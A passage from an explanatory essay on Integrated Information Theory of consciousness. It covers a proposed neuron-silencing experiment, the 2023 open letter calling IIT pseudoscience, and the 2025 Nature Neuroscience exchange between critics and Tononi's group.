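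If the volunteer's description changes, either the method disturbed other cells or the disabled cells would have fired at some point, perhaps when the volunteer started to think about the picture. A functionalist can explain either case without IIT. An animal's trained response would raise the same problem.

The experiment could still be informative. If supporters of the rival theories commit in advance to predicting no change, and a change occurs, they will have to explain it. A result of no change would be harder to interpret. IIT's supporters might accept that their prediction failed, or they might argue that the volunteers' reports missed a real change in experience. If they argued the latter, the experiment could not refute the prediction.

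A positive result would be the best evidence so far that unrealized possibilities in a brain's wiring matter to experience, and it would weaken Brette's objection to them. But it would not show that the possibilities must belong to separate physical units. A faithful simulation also has silent simulated neurons that would fire if the program's state were different, and a functionalist could say that those are enough.

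### The charge of pseudoscience

In September 2023, shortly after news reports about Cogitate's first results, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected to coverage that presented it as a leading, well-tested theory. They argued that the experiments had tested only secondary ideas, many of which other theories share, and that IIT's core claims remained untestable.

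The letter's signatories wrote that, according to IIT, organoids and human fetuses at very early stages are likely to be conscious, and an inactive grid of logic gates could be more conscious than a person. They also warned that public acceptance of IIT could affect policy on organoid research, coma patients, abortion and AI.

"Likely" goes further than Owen and colleagues' conditional claim, though it can be defended if it means only that even a minute complex has some experience. A reader of the letter could easily take it to mean a much richer experience, which IIT does not imply about any existing organoid. A surprising implication can still be testable. Kleiner and Hoel make a similar point about Aaronson's grids, arguing that a counterintuitive prediction does not by itself show that a theory is false.

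SelfAwarePatterns' *Integrated information theory as pseudoscience?* (2023) argues that IIT is hard to falsify because it allows both for conscious systems that nobody could detect, such as the grid, and for systems that behave like conscious beings without being conscious. Other theories have similar weaknesses, but most describe how consciousness works in human or animal brains, whereas IIT's main advocates present it as true of everything.

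In March 2025, *Nature Neuroscience* published an exchange that revived the dispute. A large group of critics, writing as IIT-Concerned, again argued that the theory's core is unscientific because it cannot be tested even in principle. Tononi and his collaborators replied that the conflict is between two paradigms. They described one as starting from experience and asking what physical systems must be like to account for it, and the other as starting from functions and leaving experience out. In a third article, Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth argued that neither the charge of "pseudoscience" nor Tononi's counter-charge of "pseudo-consciousness" helps the field.

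Some of the controversy over IIT comes from its metaphysics. The Brains Blog's *Consciousness and the Overton Window of Science, Part II* notes the influence of philosophical idealism on the theory's leading proponents, who describe conscious minds as the foundation of the rest of reality. No brain scan could test that. But the failed prediction in the Cogitate study shows that people can derive risky claims from IIT and find them wrong, so "pseudoscience" is a poor description of the whole theory. The critics have a stronger case against its claims about systems that cannot report, or whose reports its proponents would reject, such as the simulated organoid.
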